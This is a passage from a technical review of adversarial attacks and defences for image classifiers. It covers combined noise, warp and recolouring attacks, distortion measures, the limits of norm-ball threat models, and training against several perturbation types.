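| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding 0.4 pixels of flow to the full amount of noise lowered accuracy from 36.09% to 22.81%. The attack success rate rose from 56% to 72%, and both distances fell. Noise alone would need more than 8 steps to match that success rate, and the extra steps would presumably increase its distortion further. Flow alone at its full limit was slightly weaker than the combination and had nearly twice the LPIPS distance.

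Without the multipliers, LPIPS fell only from 0.0028 to 0.0026 and SSIM rose only from 0.982 to 0.984, a reduction in distortion that is probably too small to see. It is safer to conclude that the combination fooled the classifier on many more images at about the same measured distortion.

An extra warp probably reduces distortion because it lets the attack succeed sooner, after a smaller change. Once the network mislabels a picture, changing it further does little to improve the attack's objective, and the smoothness penalty starts to undo unnecessary warping. When the attack fails on a picture, it probably keeps increasing the noise towards the limit. Jordan and colleagues do not say whether their averages include these failures. If the averages do include them, some of the reduction comes from having fewer failures, and the successful pictures may look no better than those made without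 the extra warp.

They also tested a grid of noise and flow limits. The lines joining attacks of equal strength were nearly straight, so an attacker could trade noise for flow at a nearly constant rate without losing strength. The lines of equal LPIPS distance had a different shape and in places crossed the equal-strength lines almost at right angles. Among attacks of equal strength, a mixture of noise and flow therefore gave the lowest LPIPS distance.

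### Splitting one budget

The attack with 8 steps of noise and 0.4 pixels of flow adds a warp to the full noise attack. In a stricter comparison, the attacker gives up some noise in exchange for the warp. The attack with 4 steps and 0.8 pixels does this by halving both full limits. At 28.20%, it was stronger than full noise but weaker than full flow. It distorted images less than full flow did, with an LPIPS score of 2.67 instead of 5.00.

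Tramèr and Boneh studied budget-splitting in general and called the result an affine attack. For noise with rotation and translation, the attacker chooses a share β between 0 and 1 and gets these limits:

```
noise:                      (1 − β) × full limit
rotation and translation:        β  × full limit
```

With β = 0.5, limits of 4 steps and 30 degrees become 2 steps and 15 degrees. The attacker can still choose to use just one type by setting β to 0 or 1.

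Splitting an attack between two kinds of noise, such as L-infinity and L1, provably gains nothing against a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and checks the sign of the total. The most that noise can change this total is proportional to the limit on the noise. Suppose full L-infinity noise can lower the correct class's score by 3 and full L1 noise can lower it by 5. Half of each lowers it by 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, which is less than the 5 from L1 noise alone. The proof extends to networks that behave linearly near each picture.

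For rotation and translation, by contrast, Tramèr and Boneh prove that the affine attack can cause strictly more errors than an attacker who picks the better single type for each picture. Their proof uses artificial data in which one value in the picture is strongly related to the label and many others are weakly related to it. A rotation or translation can move the strong value to any of N positions. The result holds when N is more than 2 and a linear classifier gives every value a positive weight, with the largest on the strong one.

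One plausible intuition is that extra positions bring diminishing returns. For example, the best of ten positions might lower the score by 4 and the best of five by 3, while full noise lowers it by 4 and half the noise by 2. Using half of each budget would then lower the score by 3 + 2 = 5, more than either attack type alone at full budget.

The experiments used 1,000 test images for each comparison, on neural networks trained against both types of attack. One of the datasets was MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

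| Pictures | Types of change | Accuracy, attacker picks one type | Accuracy, attacker splits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity noise, rotation + translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise, rotation + translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise, L1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The attack combined noise with rotation and translation by drawing random rotations and translations within the reduced limits, running a noise attack on each resulting image with the remaining budget, and keeping the worst result. On CIFAR-10, the full limits were 4 steps of noise, 30 degrees and 3 pixels. Splitting the budget lowered accuracy by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on MNIST, so the strength of combinations cannot come only from a second full budget.

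Tramèr and Boneh say that combining two kinds of noise is no stronger than picking one, although the combination lowered accuracy by 3 points more. A small gain is compatible with their theory because real networks are only roughly linear.

The affine attack holds the total budget constant, but not necessarily the visible distortion. Tramèr and Boneh did not measure perceptual distance, and a 15-degree tilt is easy to see with or without added noise. Their result is more convincing as evidence that warps and noise reinforce each other than as evidence about unnoticeable attacks.

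### Minimising LPIPS directly

Jordan and colleagues also compared two attacks with the limits removed. Each attack looked for a picture that fooled the noise-trained network at the smallest possible LPIPS distance. One could only add noise, and the other could also warp the picture. Both fooled the network on every picture they tried, so they differed only in distortion.

| Attack | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
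|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.231 | 0.0383 |
| Noise + flow | 0.158 | 0.0245 |

The combination reduced the LPIPS distance by 32% and 1 − SSIM by 36%. Because the attack did not optimise SSIM, the second reduction makes it less likely that the attack merely exploited a weakness in LPIPS. These figures were probably obtained with the same multipliers as before, because Jordan and colleagues describe the changes to these pictures as far harder to notice than those from their other attacks.

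Unlimited noise can turn any picture into any other. The noise attack could therefore have produced every picture that the combined attack produced, so the lowest possible LPIPS distance is the same for both. The gap must come from the search, which failed to find pictures with a lower distance that the noise attack could have produced. This supports the argument that an attacker finds warped pictures more easily when the displacements are parameters, but it doesn't show which pictures a bounded threat model contains. The choice of network may also have helped the combined attack, since this network had been trained against noise but not against warps.

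### Adding recolouring

Laidlaw and Feizi repeated the experiment with a third type of change, their recolouring attack ReColorAdv. They used the CIELUV version with a limit of 0.06, together with noise of up to 8 steps and StAdv. The table shows the accuracy of some of their networks in per cent.

| Network trained against | No attack | Noise | Flow | Recolouring | Noise + flow | Noise + recolouring | Flow + recolouring | All three |
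|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 84.8 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 50.6 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| Flow | 82.7 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 45.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Noise + flow | 82.1 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| All three | 88.9 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 17.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
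| Noise (TRADES) | 84.4 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 5.7 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its output between a picture and its attacked copy. The TRADES network kept 53.6% accuracy under noise alone. Adding flow, which warps the picture, cut accuracy to 8.6%, and adding recolouring as well cut it to 5.7%. Recolouring had a larger effect when the attacker could not warp the picture, cutting accuracy under noise from 53.6% to 22.0%.

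The TRADES network did better than the ResNet32 networks against most of the attacks, but it was also wider, which may explain some of its advantage.

When Laidlaw and Feizi ran their combined noise and flow attack for 100 steps, their network trained on both kept 9.9% accuracy, almost the same as the 9.74% that Jordan and colleagues had found earlier. With 300 steps it kept 7.6%, as in the table.

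Laidlaw and Feizi also compared distortion by varying the limits on noise and recolouring, then plotting error rate and LPIPS distance. At the standard limits, combining the two greatly increased the error rate with little increase in LPIPS. At any given attack strength, a combination gave the lowest LPIPS distance, as it had for noise and flow. They presented these results only as a graph and used the AlexNet version of LPIPS, which faint noise can easily fool.

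### Signs of an incomplete search

As the earlier StAdv example showed, an imperfect search can make a combined attack weaker than one of its parts. In two other published results, the combined attack was also slightly weaker. The flow-trained network of Jordan and colleagues kept 0.36% accuracy under noise alone and 0.39% under noise with rotation and translation. The network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained against all three changes kept 3.3% under flow and recolouring, and 3.6% under all three.

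More steps helped the combined attacks most. The table shows the accuracy Laidlaw and Feizi measured on the TRADES network after 100 and 300 steps.

| Attack on the TRADES network | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| Flow | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| Noise + recolouring | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Noise + flow | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| All three | 8.1% | 5.7% |

The noise attack had almost stopped improving by step 100, but the combinations were still improving. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks need longer because they have more parameters. Some may still have been improving at step 300, so the published accuracies probably understate how strong the combinations are. The effect of a longer search on distortion is harder to predict, because the search could find smaller changes or fool the classifier on difficult pictures with larger ones.

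### Whether people would notice

The evidence that distortion is equal comes from LPIPS and SSIM, but people may weigh noise and warps differently than either measure does. In the comparison by Jordan and colleagues, flow at its full limit had a much larger LPIPS distance than noise at 8 steps. But in the ImageNet user study described earlier, people noticed noise at 8/255 in 39% of pairs and StAdv at its medium bound in 17%.

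If people also tend to spot noise on CIFAR-10 images, an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed might do better with flow alone. Full flow left 24.30% accuracy, only slightly more than the 22.81% left by full noise with a little flow. The user study involved larger pictures and different networks, so this is only a possibility, but the best mixture for fooling a network at a given LPIPS distance may not be the best one for fooling people.

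Combining all three changes at their usual limits could also make the alteration easier to notice. People in that study noticed recolouring in 42% of pairs at the 0.06 limit. If they spotted each of the three changes independently, they would notice at least one in about 70% of pictures. Attacks on real pictures often succeed before reaching every limit, which would lower that figure. Laidlaw and Feizi show example pictures in which the combined changes look fainter than the separate ones, but a few examples cannot show whether this is typical.

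### DASH on recent robust networks

Robustness to noise has improved a great deal since 2019. The noise-trained networks in these experiments kept 31% to 54% accuracy at 8/255, while the best network on RobustBench keeps about 75% against a stronger noise attack. The percentages above therefore no longer describe the best defences.

Nafi and colleagues tested DASH, their weighted mixture of noise attacks, on seven recent robust networks, using 1,000 random test images from each dataset. One of the networks, by Cui and colleagues (2024), classifies CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. The table compares DASH with some competing attacks on that network, with SSIM on a scale of 0 to 100.

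| Attack | Success rate, no cleaning | Average success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 82.56% | 76.77% | 92.09 | 0.0167 |
| DiffAttack | 77.50% | 77.24% | 91.16 | 0.0169 |
| AdvAD | 82.20% | 79.14% | 83.18 | 0.0288 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100.00% | 84.14% | 94.38 | 0.0153 |
| DASH | 100.00% | 99.77% | 94.43 | 0.0139 |

AdvAD and DiffAttack are recent attacks that use diffusion techniques to make the change to the image hard to see. The average covers five settings. In one, the network receives the attacked image directly, and in the other four, a program first processes the image to remove the attack, for example with JPEG compression.

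DASH had a much higher success rate than AdvAD, with less measured distortion. But the Carlini–Wagner attack from 2017, which is one of the attacks inside DASH, also fooled the network on every picture when there was no cleaning, at almost the same SSIM as DASH. Against a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, DASH succeeded on 97.62% of pictures and Carlini–Wagner on 97.27%.

DASH's advantage is that its adversarial images still fool the classifier after cleaning. Under the most effective cleaning method on the CIFAR-100 network, Carlini–Wagner's success rate fell to 57.71%, while DASH's stayed at 99.61%. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to DASH continuing to perturb an image after the classifier first mislabels it. Carlini–Wagner has a setting that requires the wrong label to outscore the others by a larger margin, which they leave at zero in DASH. Raising it might produce some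 of the same benefit without combining attacks.

DASH's pictures almost certainly fall outside the usual norm ball. Its three stages may together move a pixel by up to 21 steps, as calculated earlier, and Carlini–Wagner has no hard limit, only a penalty on the L2 size of the change. In their supplement, Nafi and colleagues list results for five white-box mixtures, all of which include Carlini–Wagner. They do not report the pixel norms of the final pictures.

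The success rates also suggest that DASH's pictures are outside the 8/255 ball. Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.71% robust accuracy for their network within that ball, so attacks there produced a wrong label for about 26% of all test pictures. If DASH's pictures were in the same ball, the true robust accuracy of such a network would be below 3%, and the attacks behind the 73.71% figure would have failed on about three quarters of the pictures that an attacker can break. Nafi and colleagues report a success rate of 73.24% on that network even for AutoAttack, so they probably ran it with a looser bound too.

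The distortion scores also suggest that DASH changes images more than noise at 8/255 does. In the 2019 experiments, 1 − SSIM was about 0.018 for that noise. For DASH on the CIFAR-100 network, it was 0.056, about three times as much, on images of the same size. SSIM scores can vary slightly between software implementations, but probably not by a factor of three. DASH therefore provides evidence that attacks can defeat recent robust networks while keeping SSIM near 0.94, but it does not contradict the networks' measured robustness inside the norm ball.

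All the attacks in DASH change pixel values directly, so its results don't show how recent networks would handle noise and warping together. The 2019 results suggest that better noise robustness might help somewhat. The TRADES network, which resisted noise much better than the ordinary noise-trained one, was also more accurate under flow (26.6% against 16.0%) and under noise with flow (8.6% against 2.7%). Even so, the combination fooled the TRADES network on about 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

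## Where norm balls and human perception disagree

Training against noise prepared the networks only for changes inside a norm ball, and a slight warp or colour change usually takes a picture outside it. A norm ball can also include pictures that people would label differently from the original. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout such a ball is wrong about those pictures, but a robustness test counts its answers as correct.

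### Similar pictures outside the ball

Suppose a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, with one vertical edge between them. An attacker shifts it one pixel to the right and fills the gap with black, which turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so only 96 values change, each by 1. The L2 size of the change is the square root of 96, or about 9.8, while no change inside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 has an L2 size above 1.74. The L-infinity size of the shift is 1, the largest possible.

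By the L1 norm, however, the same shift is no larger than full-strength noise. Its L1 size is 96, while noise that changes every value by 8/255 has an L1 size of 96.4.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two small images that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted until a network mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the change had an L2 norm of at least 15.83 and an L-infinity norm of at least 0.87.

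### Why a larger ball does not help

An L-infinity ball would need a radius of 1 to include the one-pixel shift, and it would then contain every possible picture. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can already turn any picture into the same plain grey square, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. The classifier has to give that square a single label, so it fails on every picture from the other classes. CIFAR-10's test set is split equally among ten classes, so no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 10% at this radius.

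Low-contrast pictures become indistinguishable at an even smaller radius. If all the values in two pictures are between 0.3 and 0.7, a radius of 0.2 is enough to turn both the same uniform grey.

An L2 ball would need a radius of 9.8 to include the shift. That ball would still exclude the grey square, because turning the black and white picture grey takes an L2 change of 27.7. But Sharif and colleagues found that people often mislabel CIFAR-10 pictures after certain changes with an L2 size of only 6, which the ball would also include.

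In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why no radius makes a norm ball match human perception. Suppose one altered version of a goldfinch photograph still shows a goldfinch, while another shows a pineapple and is closer to the original. Any ball that includes the altered goldfinch also includes the pineapple. Shrinking the ball to exclude the pineapple excludes the altered goldfinch too, so a classifier can be robust throughout the ball and still misclassify that image.

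In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any L2 ball around the original image that contains one change also contains the other. The same problem arises with any photograph of a small object, because covering the object takes only a small L2 change.

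A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two of different classes, so every horse would be closer to every other horse than to any truck. Anyone who had it could label every new picture correctly by finding the nearest match among one labelled example of each class. A threat model needs only a distance that works for slight changes to one picture, which the proof does not rule out.

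Sharif and colleagues also warn against simply combining several distances. A threat model that requires a picture to be within every limit leaves out everything that any one of them excludes, while one that requires it to be within at least one limit includes every unsuitable picture that any of them allows. Adding an SSIM limit to a norm bound could therefore still fail in both ways. The transformed horse had an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original, while a portrait with another person's face swapped in scored 0.95.

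### People's labels at equal norm sizes

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online for three studies to test whether changes of equal norm size affect people equally. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw pictures altered by ordinary attacks on networks that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. A third saw pictures with changes of about the same norm size that were meant to mislead people as well as the network.

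For the L0 study, a team member edited MNIST digits by hand. For the other two studies, an algorithm steered the changes towards low SSIM for the third group and high SSIM for the ordinary attacks. The table shows how often people chose the original label.

| Norm | Pictures | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
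| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People were confident in their labels for the edited digits, averaging 4.19 out of 5, and the majority vote did not match the original label for any digit.

The CIFAR-10 limits were much looser than usual. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench bound of 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits might make it impossible to fool people. They also tested whether people still recognised the object, not whether they noticed a change.

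The visual effect of an L2 change also depends on the number of pixels. The noise on the 224 by 224 goldfinch photograph had an L2 size of 19, which typically changes a color value by about 12 steps out of 255. On a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 picture, an L2 size of 16 typically changes a color value by about 74 steps.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, compared two changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, matched in L2 size for each picture. One was random noise, and the other was a visible change designed to keep a network's original answer while making the picture hard for people to recognise. A second network, not used in the attack, still recognised about 49% of the pictures with the designed change and about 15% of those with random noise. Because the changes were the same size, the difference came from their structure. Borji used the second network as a substitute for people and tested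 only five human participants, so the percentages may not apply to human vision.

An L1 limit restricts the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. A total of 20 can turn 20 values from black to white, or change 1,275 values by 4 steps of 1/255 each. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested three attacks on ImageNet pictures with a total of 20, with and without a cap on the change to each value. For one attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, a cap of 4 steps reduced the median LPIPS distance from 0.0155 to 0.0049, while the success rate fell only from about 89% to 85%. A cap of 8 steps reduced the median LPIPS distance of the other two attacks by 26% and 38%.

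The capped attacks might have scored better because they used less of their L1 budget. To check this in a separate test, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each picture at the L1 size the capped attack had used. The median largest change to any value was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. They did not report LPIPS for these matched pairs, so the LPIPS reduction is shown only for equal L1 budgets, not for equal L1 sizes. It also does not prove that people would find the capped changes harder to see.

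Duhme and colleagues adjusted each Lp norm's bound until the attack cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal level. Norms with p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly. The usual choices of p = 1 and p = 2 were worse in most cases, although the best value varied with the model and dataset.

### Changes inside the ball that alter the class

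Even ordinary pictures of different classes can be close together under some norms. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows an MNIST 7 and 9 with an L1 distance of 19.9 and an L2 distance of 3.21. Under L0, L1 and L2, a digit from another class can be closer to the original than a noisy copy of the original is. L-infinity separates this 7 and 9 much better, at a distance of 0.996, because at least one pixel changes almost completely from black to white.

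But an attacker does not have to use an ordinary digit. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a digit, finds the training picture of another class that matches it most closely after small rotations and shifts, and makes the digit look more like that picture while staying within the norm limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The study counted a digit's class as changed if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new label.

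| Method | Limit on the change | Digits whose class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Program, L0 | about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| Program, L-infinity | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L-infinity | 0.3 | 26% |
| Program, L-infinity | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L-infinity | 0.4 | 88% |

For the digits that the program successfully changed within the 0.3 limit, an ordinary network matched people's new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. This comparison used only 21 digits, but networks trained at larger radii also matched people's labels less often. Adversarial training had made the networks insensitive to changes that altered which digit people saw.

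A certificate does not prevent this error. One network in the study was proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87% of the test digits under any change within a limit of 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the true label never changes inside the ball.

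The network could still score well on the ordinary test set because MNIST contains only centred, tidy digits. Tramèr and colleagues note that such a network might, for example, use the number of bright pixels. This count helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and withstands noise of 0.4, although a bright image is not necessarily an 8.

The limits in these experiments are about 10 to 13 times 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could resist such large changes. They expect the same problem on natural images as networks become more robust, and cite earlier work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print.

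### How often this happens at the usual bound

The labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues directly estimates how often attacks at 8/255 change a picture so much that it no longer fits its original label. Of the attacked pictures that fooled the network, 1,902 still fitted their label and 727, about 7% of CIFAR-10's full test set, did not. A picture counted as fitting its label if at least two of the four labellers (three people and GPT-4) chose that label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 72% of the network's failures were real mistakes.

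Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked pictures correctly. The three raters averaged about 64% on the pictures that had fooled the network, and the estimate assumes that they would have got the other 7,371 right. That assumption is generous, and the attack targeted the network rather than the raters. But the raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of those that had fooled the network, so roughly 3 of the 9.5 points of human error are not due to the attack.

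The team separately trained networks of many sizes and projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computation they used. This matches the human estimate, which suggests that invalid pictures may cause much of the limit. But the human estimate relies on only three raters and the projection on a long extrapolation, so the two figures could agree partly by chance.

Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The corrected network score is probably too favourable, because the ball around each removed picture also contains milder changes, one of which might have fooled the network without changing the class. Even with this advantage, the network scores 17 points below the human estimate. The more recent network's robust accuracy on the standard test is 75.28%, about 15 points below the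 uncorrected human estimate.

### What a norm ball can still test

A threat model can serve as a minimum test even if it leaves out many pictures that look the same as the original, but the pictures it includes must keep their true class so that every failure is a real mistake. The 8/255 ball comes fairly close to meeting this condition on CIFAR-10, although the share of invalid pictures depends on the network and the attack. A smaller radius would include fewer invalid pictures but would also make the test easier.

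Norms are also convenient, and they allow certificates that cover even attacks nobody has invented yet. No comparable proof is possible for all pictures that look the same until someone defines that set precisely. The certified MNIST network shows the danger of choosing too large a radius, but a certificate at a small radius can still guarantee correct answers.

Training a classifier against attacks inside one norm ball can also make it more robust to attacks outside that ball. *Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports that training against L-infinity changes improves robustness under other Lp norms surprisingly well. In experiments by Jordan and colleagues, training against noise even gave some protection from warping.

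That protection was weak, however, and the same network failed on most pictures when the attack combined noise with flow. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single type of perturbation that is simple to define is probably insufficient. In another example, from Borji's study, adversarial training did not stop a network from confidently keeping its answer as the designed changes made the picture unrecognisable.

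Tramèr and colleagues suggest that pursuing norm-ball robustness may be "inherently futile" as a way to resist arbitrary adversarial examples. They found that MNIST networks trained for norm-ball robustness, even at radii below 0.1, were worse than an ordinary network at recognising digits whose class had changed. This is a good reason to choose the radius carefully and also test for excessive insensitivity.

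Norm-ball robustness remains useful. The 1,902 valid pictures that fooled the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still fitted their original labels, and no pixel value had changed by more than about 3% of its range. A network that fails on such pictures is unreliable even against small changes. The evidence supports only the criticism that passing a norm-ball test is not enough, because an attacker can also use changes outside the ball.

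## Training a classifier against several perturbation types

Adding other perturbation types to training greatly reduces the weaknesses of networks trained only against noise. However, a network trained against several types usually resists each one less well than a network trained against that type alone. Most methods train against a union of types, where the attacker applies one type per image, and a few train against compositions, where the attacker applies several types to the same image.

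### Choosing which attack to train on

To make a network resist noise, warps and recolouring, a trainer can draw one type at random for each batch of pictures, attack the whole batch with it and update the weights as usual. This rule needs the least computation, about as much as training against one type, but it doesn't train the network more on the type it handles worst.

Tramèr and Boneh instead attack every picture with every type. They then either average the losses or train only on the attacked copy with the highest loss:

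```
random type:   L(type k),  with k drawn afresh for each batch
average:       ( L(noise) + L(warp) + L(recolour) ) / 3
worst type:    max( L(noise), L(warp), L(recolour) )
```

If the losses on a picture are 0.4 for noise, 2.3 for the warp and 0.9 for recolouring, the average is 1.2 and the worst is 2.3. Under the average rule, the network can reduce its training loss by lowering the noise loss to 0.1 and the recolouring loss to 0.6, although the warp still fools it. Under the worst-type rule, it must lower the warp loss to reduce its training loss. This rule matches an attacker who picks the most effective type for each picture.

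The two rules gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against an attacker who could choose L-infinity or L1 noise was 59.4% with the average rule and 61.1% with the worst-type rule. Against an attacker who could choose L-infinity noise or a rotation with translation, accuracy was 65.2% with the average rule and 65.7% with the worst-type rule. Each test used 1,000 images, too few to reliably distinguish such close figures.

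### Multi steepest descent

The worst-type rule runs each attack to the end before comparing the results. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter instead compare the perturbation types at every step of a single attack. They call the method multi steepest descent (MSD) and apply it to L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise.

Each norm has its own best direction for a small step. With the gradient (0.4, −1.3, 0.02) from the earlier PGD example, the three directions are:

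```
L-infinity:   ( 1,     −1,     1    )    every value moves equally
L2:           ( 0.29,  −0.96,  0.01 )    values move in proportion to the gradient
L1:           ( 0,     −1,     0    )    only the value with the largest gradient moves
```

MSD takes a trial step for each of the three norms and projects each result onto that norm's ball. It then continues from the image with the highest loss. The next step may follow a different norm, so the attack can switch between norms and reach an image that three separate attacks might miss.

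On CIFAR-10, the MSD network kept 47.0% accuracy against the union of the three balls, with bounds of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Earlier approaches reached 40.6%. Maini and colleagues found the average and worst-type rules hard to tune. Results varied widely between settings, and the network was often weak against one of the norms.

The table compares the work per picture for three types and ten attack steps. These are counts from the algorithms, not measured times.

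| Rule | Gradients for the attack | Extra loss evaluations | Attacked copies used in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random type | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Worst type | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| MSD | 10 | 30 | 1 |

Evaluating the loss takes less computation than calculating a gradient because it only runs the network forwards. MSD can use one gradient for all the norms because the perturbations all change the same pixel values. A warp has different parameters from noise, so adding it would require another gradient calculation and a way to apply a noise step to a warped image. *Toward Efficient Robust Training Against Union of ℓp Threat Models* describes even the multi-step attacks in earlier norm-based training as requiring too much computation to be practical.

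MSD trains a network against a union of norm balls, which leaves out mixtures of the norms. In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) choose a norm separately for each pixel value. They report that this attack is stronger than any single-norm attack against networks trained for several norms, including one they trained with MSD.

However, their attack also has more freedom than the union allows, because it gives each group of values the full budget of its norm. Suppose it changes 1,000 values by 0.03 under the L-infinity budget and one other value by 0.5 under the L1 budget. The perturbation then has an L-infinity size of 0.5, an L1 size of 30.5 and an L2 size of about 1.07, so the image is outside all three balls. The attack therefore tests a kind of composition, so its success does not contradict the accuracy that Maini and colleagues measured on the union.

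### A case where the conflict is provable

Robustness to one perturbation type can require a network to rely on features that another type destroys. Tramèr and Boneh prove this with artificial data similar to the data in their budget-splitting proof. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are almost pure noise.

For instance, suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each a random number with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak value is almost useless for predicting the label, but their sum averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore matches the label about 98% of the time.

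An L-infinity attacker with a bound of 0.04 can shift every weak value against the label. This changes the average of their sum from 200 to −200 but only lowers the strong value from 1 to 0.96. An L1 attacker with a bound of 2 can change the strong value from 1 to −1 but can change the sum by at most 2. A classifier that uses the strong value therefore resists the L-infinity attacker but fails against the L1 attacker, and the reverse is true of one that uses the sum.

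No classifier can avoid this problem. If the L-infinity attacker lowers the weak values of an example labelled +1 by 0.04, the strong value is still usually +1, but the weak values now average −0.02. If the L1 attacker reverses the strong value of an example labelled −1, that value is now usually +1, and the weak values still average −0.02. The two groups of attacked examples have the same distribution but opposite labels, so a classifier gets the same share of one group wrong as it gets right in the other. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

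Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity noise with rotation and translation, which can move the strong value to any of N positions (49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction). A classifier that ignores all those positions depends on the weak values, which noise can reverse. The average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

The theorem depends on the attack bounds, which are just large enough to reverse each kind of evidence. Tramèr and Boneh find other settings in the same data model where a classifier can resist both types of noise. They acknowledge that real images are much more complicated than the model.

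*TaFD* contains a related argument for noise and colour changes. Suppose the gradient of the loss, g, has two components, g₁ along a colour change and g₂ perpendicular to it, and the task requires 0.6 g₁ + 0.8 g₂ to be at least 1. The shortest gradient that meets this requirement is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the network must also ignore colour, g₁ has to be zero, and the shortest gradient becomes (0, 1.25). For faint L2 noise, the loss rises in proportion to the gradient's length, so ignoring colour makes this network 25% more sensitive to noise. The argument assumes that the task requirement stays the same and that the changes are small enough for the loss to behave linearly.

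### Measured losses

Tramèr and Boneh measured the conflict on real images by comparing one network trained with the worst-type rule to two networks that were each trained against a single perturbation type. If one network matched both of these on their own types, its accuracy against the union of the types would be at most the lower of their two accuracies.

| Pictures | Types | Lower accuracy of the two specialists | One network, attacker picks the type |
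|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity noise, rotation + translation | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise, L1 noise | 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity noise, rotation + translation | 71.0% | 65.7% |

The loss of 5 to 8 percentage points is small compared with the loss from leaving a perturbation type out of training. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained only against L-infinity noise kept 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could also choose L1 noise, and 8.7% when the attacker could choose a rotation and translation.

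The cause may not be a true conflict between features. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so they had the capacity to fit both types, but they did not generalise as well to new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they found no features robust to both. They also point out that training missed a simple solution. In their set-up, rotating or shifting a picture leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could detect these pixels, send those pictures to the rotation specialist and all others to the noise specialist, and match the best possible average accuracy.

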